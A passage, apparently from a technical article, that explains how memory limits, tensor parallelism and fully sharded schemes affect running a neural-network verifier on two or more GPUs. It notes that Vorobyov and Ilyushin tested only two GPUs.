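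If the verifier needs 27 GB, neither GPU can hold it, and regions can't be distributed between them without smaller batches. Tensor parallelism would make the model fit, but it would require communication in every layer and might loosen the bounds. The fully sharded scheme can't speed up a search even when the model fits, because both GPUs perform the same calculations on the same subproblems.

A user with eight GPUs could combine the two approaches by forming four pairs. Each pair would share one copy of the model and check its own regions, so the speed-up over a single pair would be at most fourfold. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two GPUs, and they list distributing parts of the input region among GPUs as future work.
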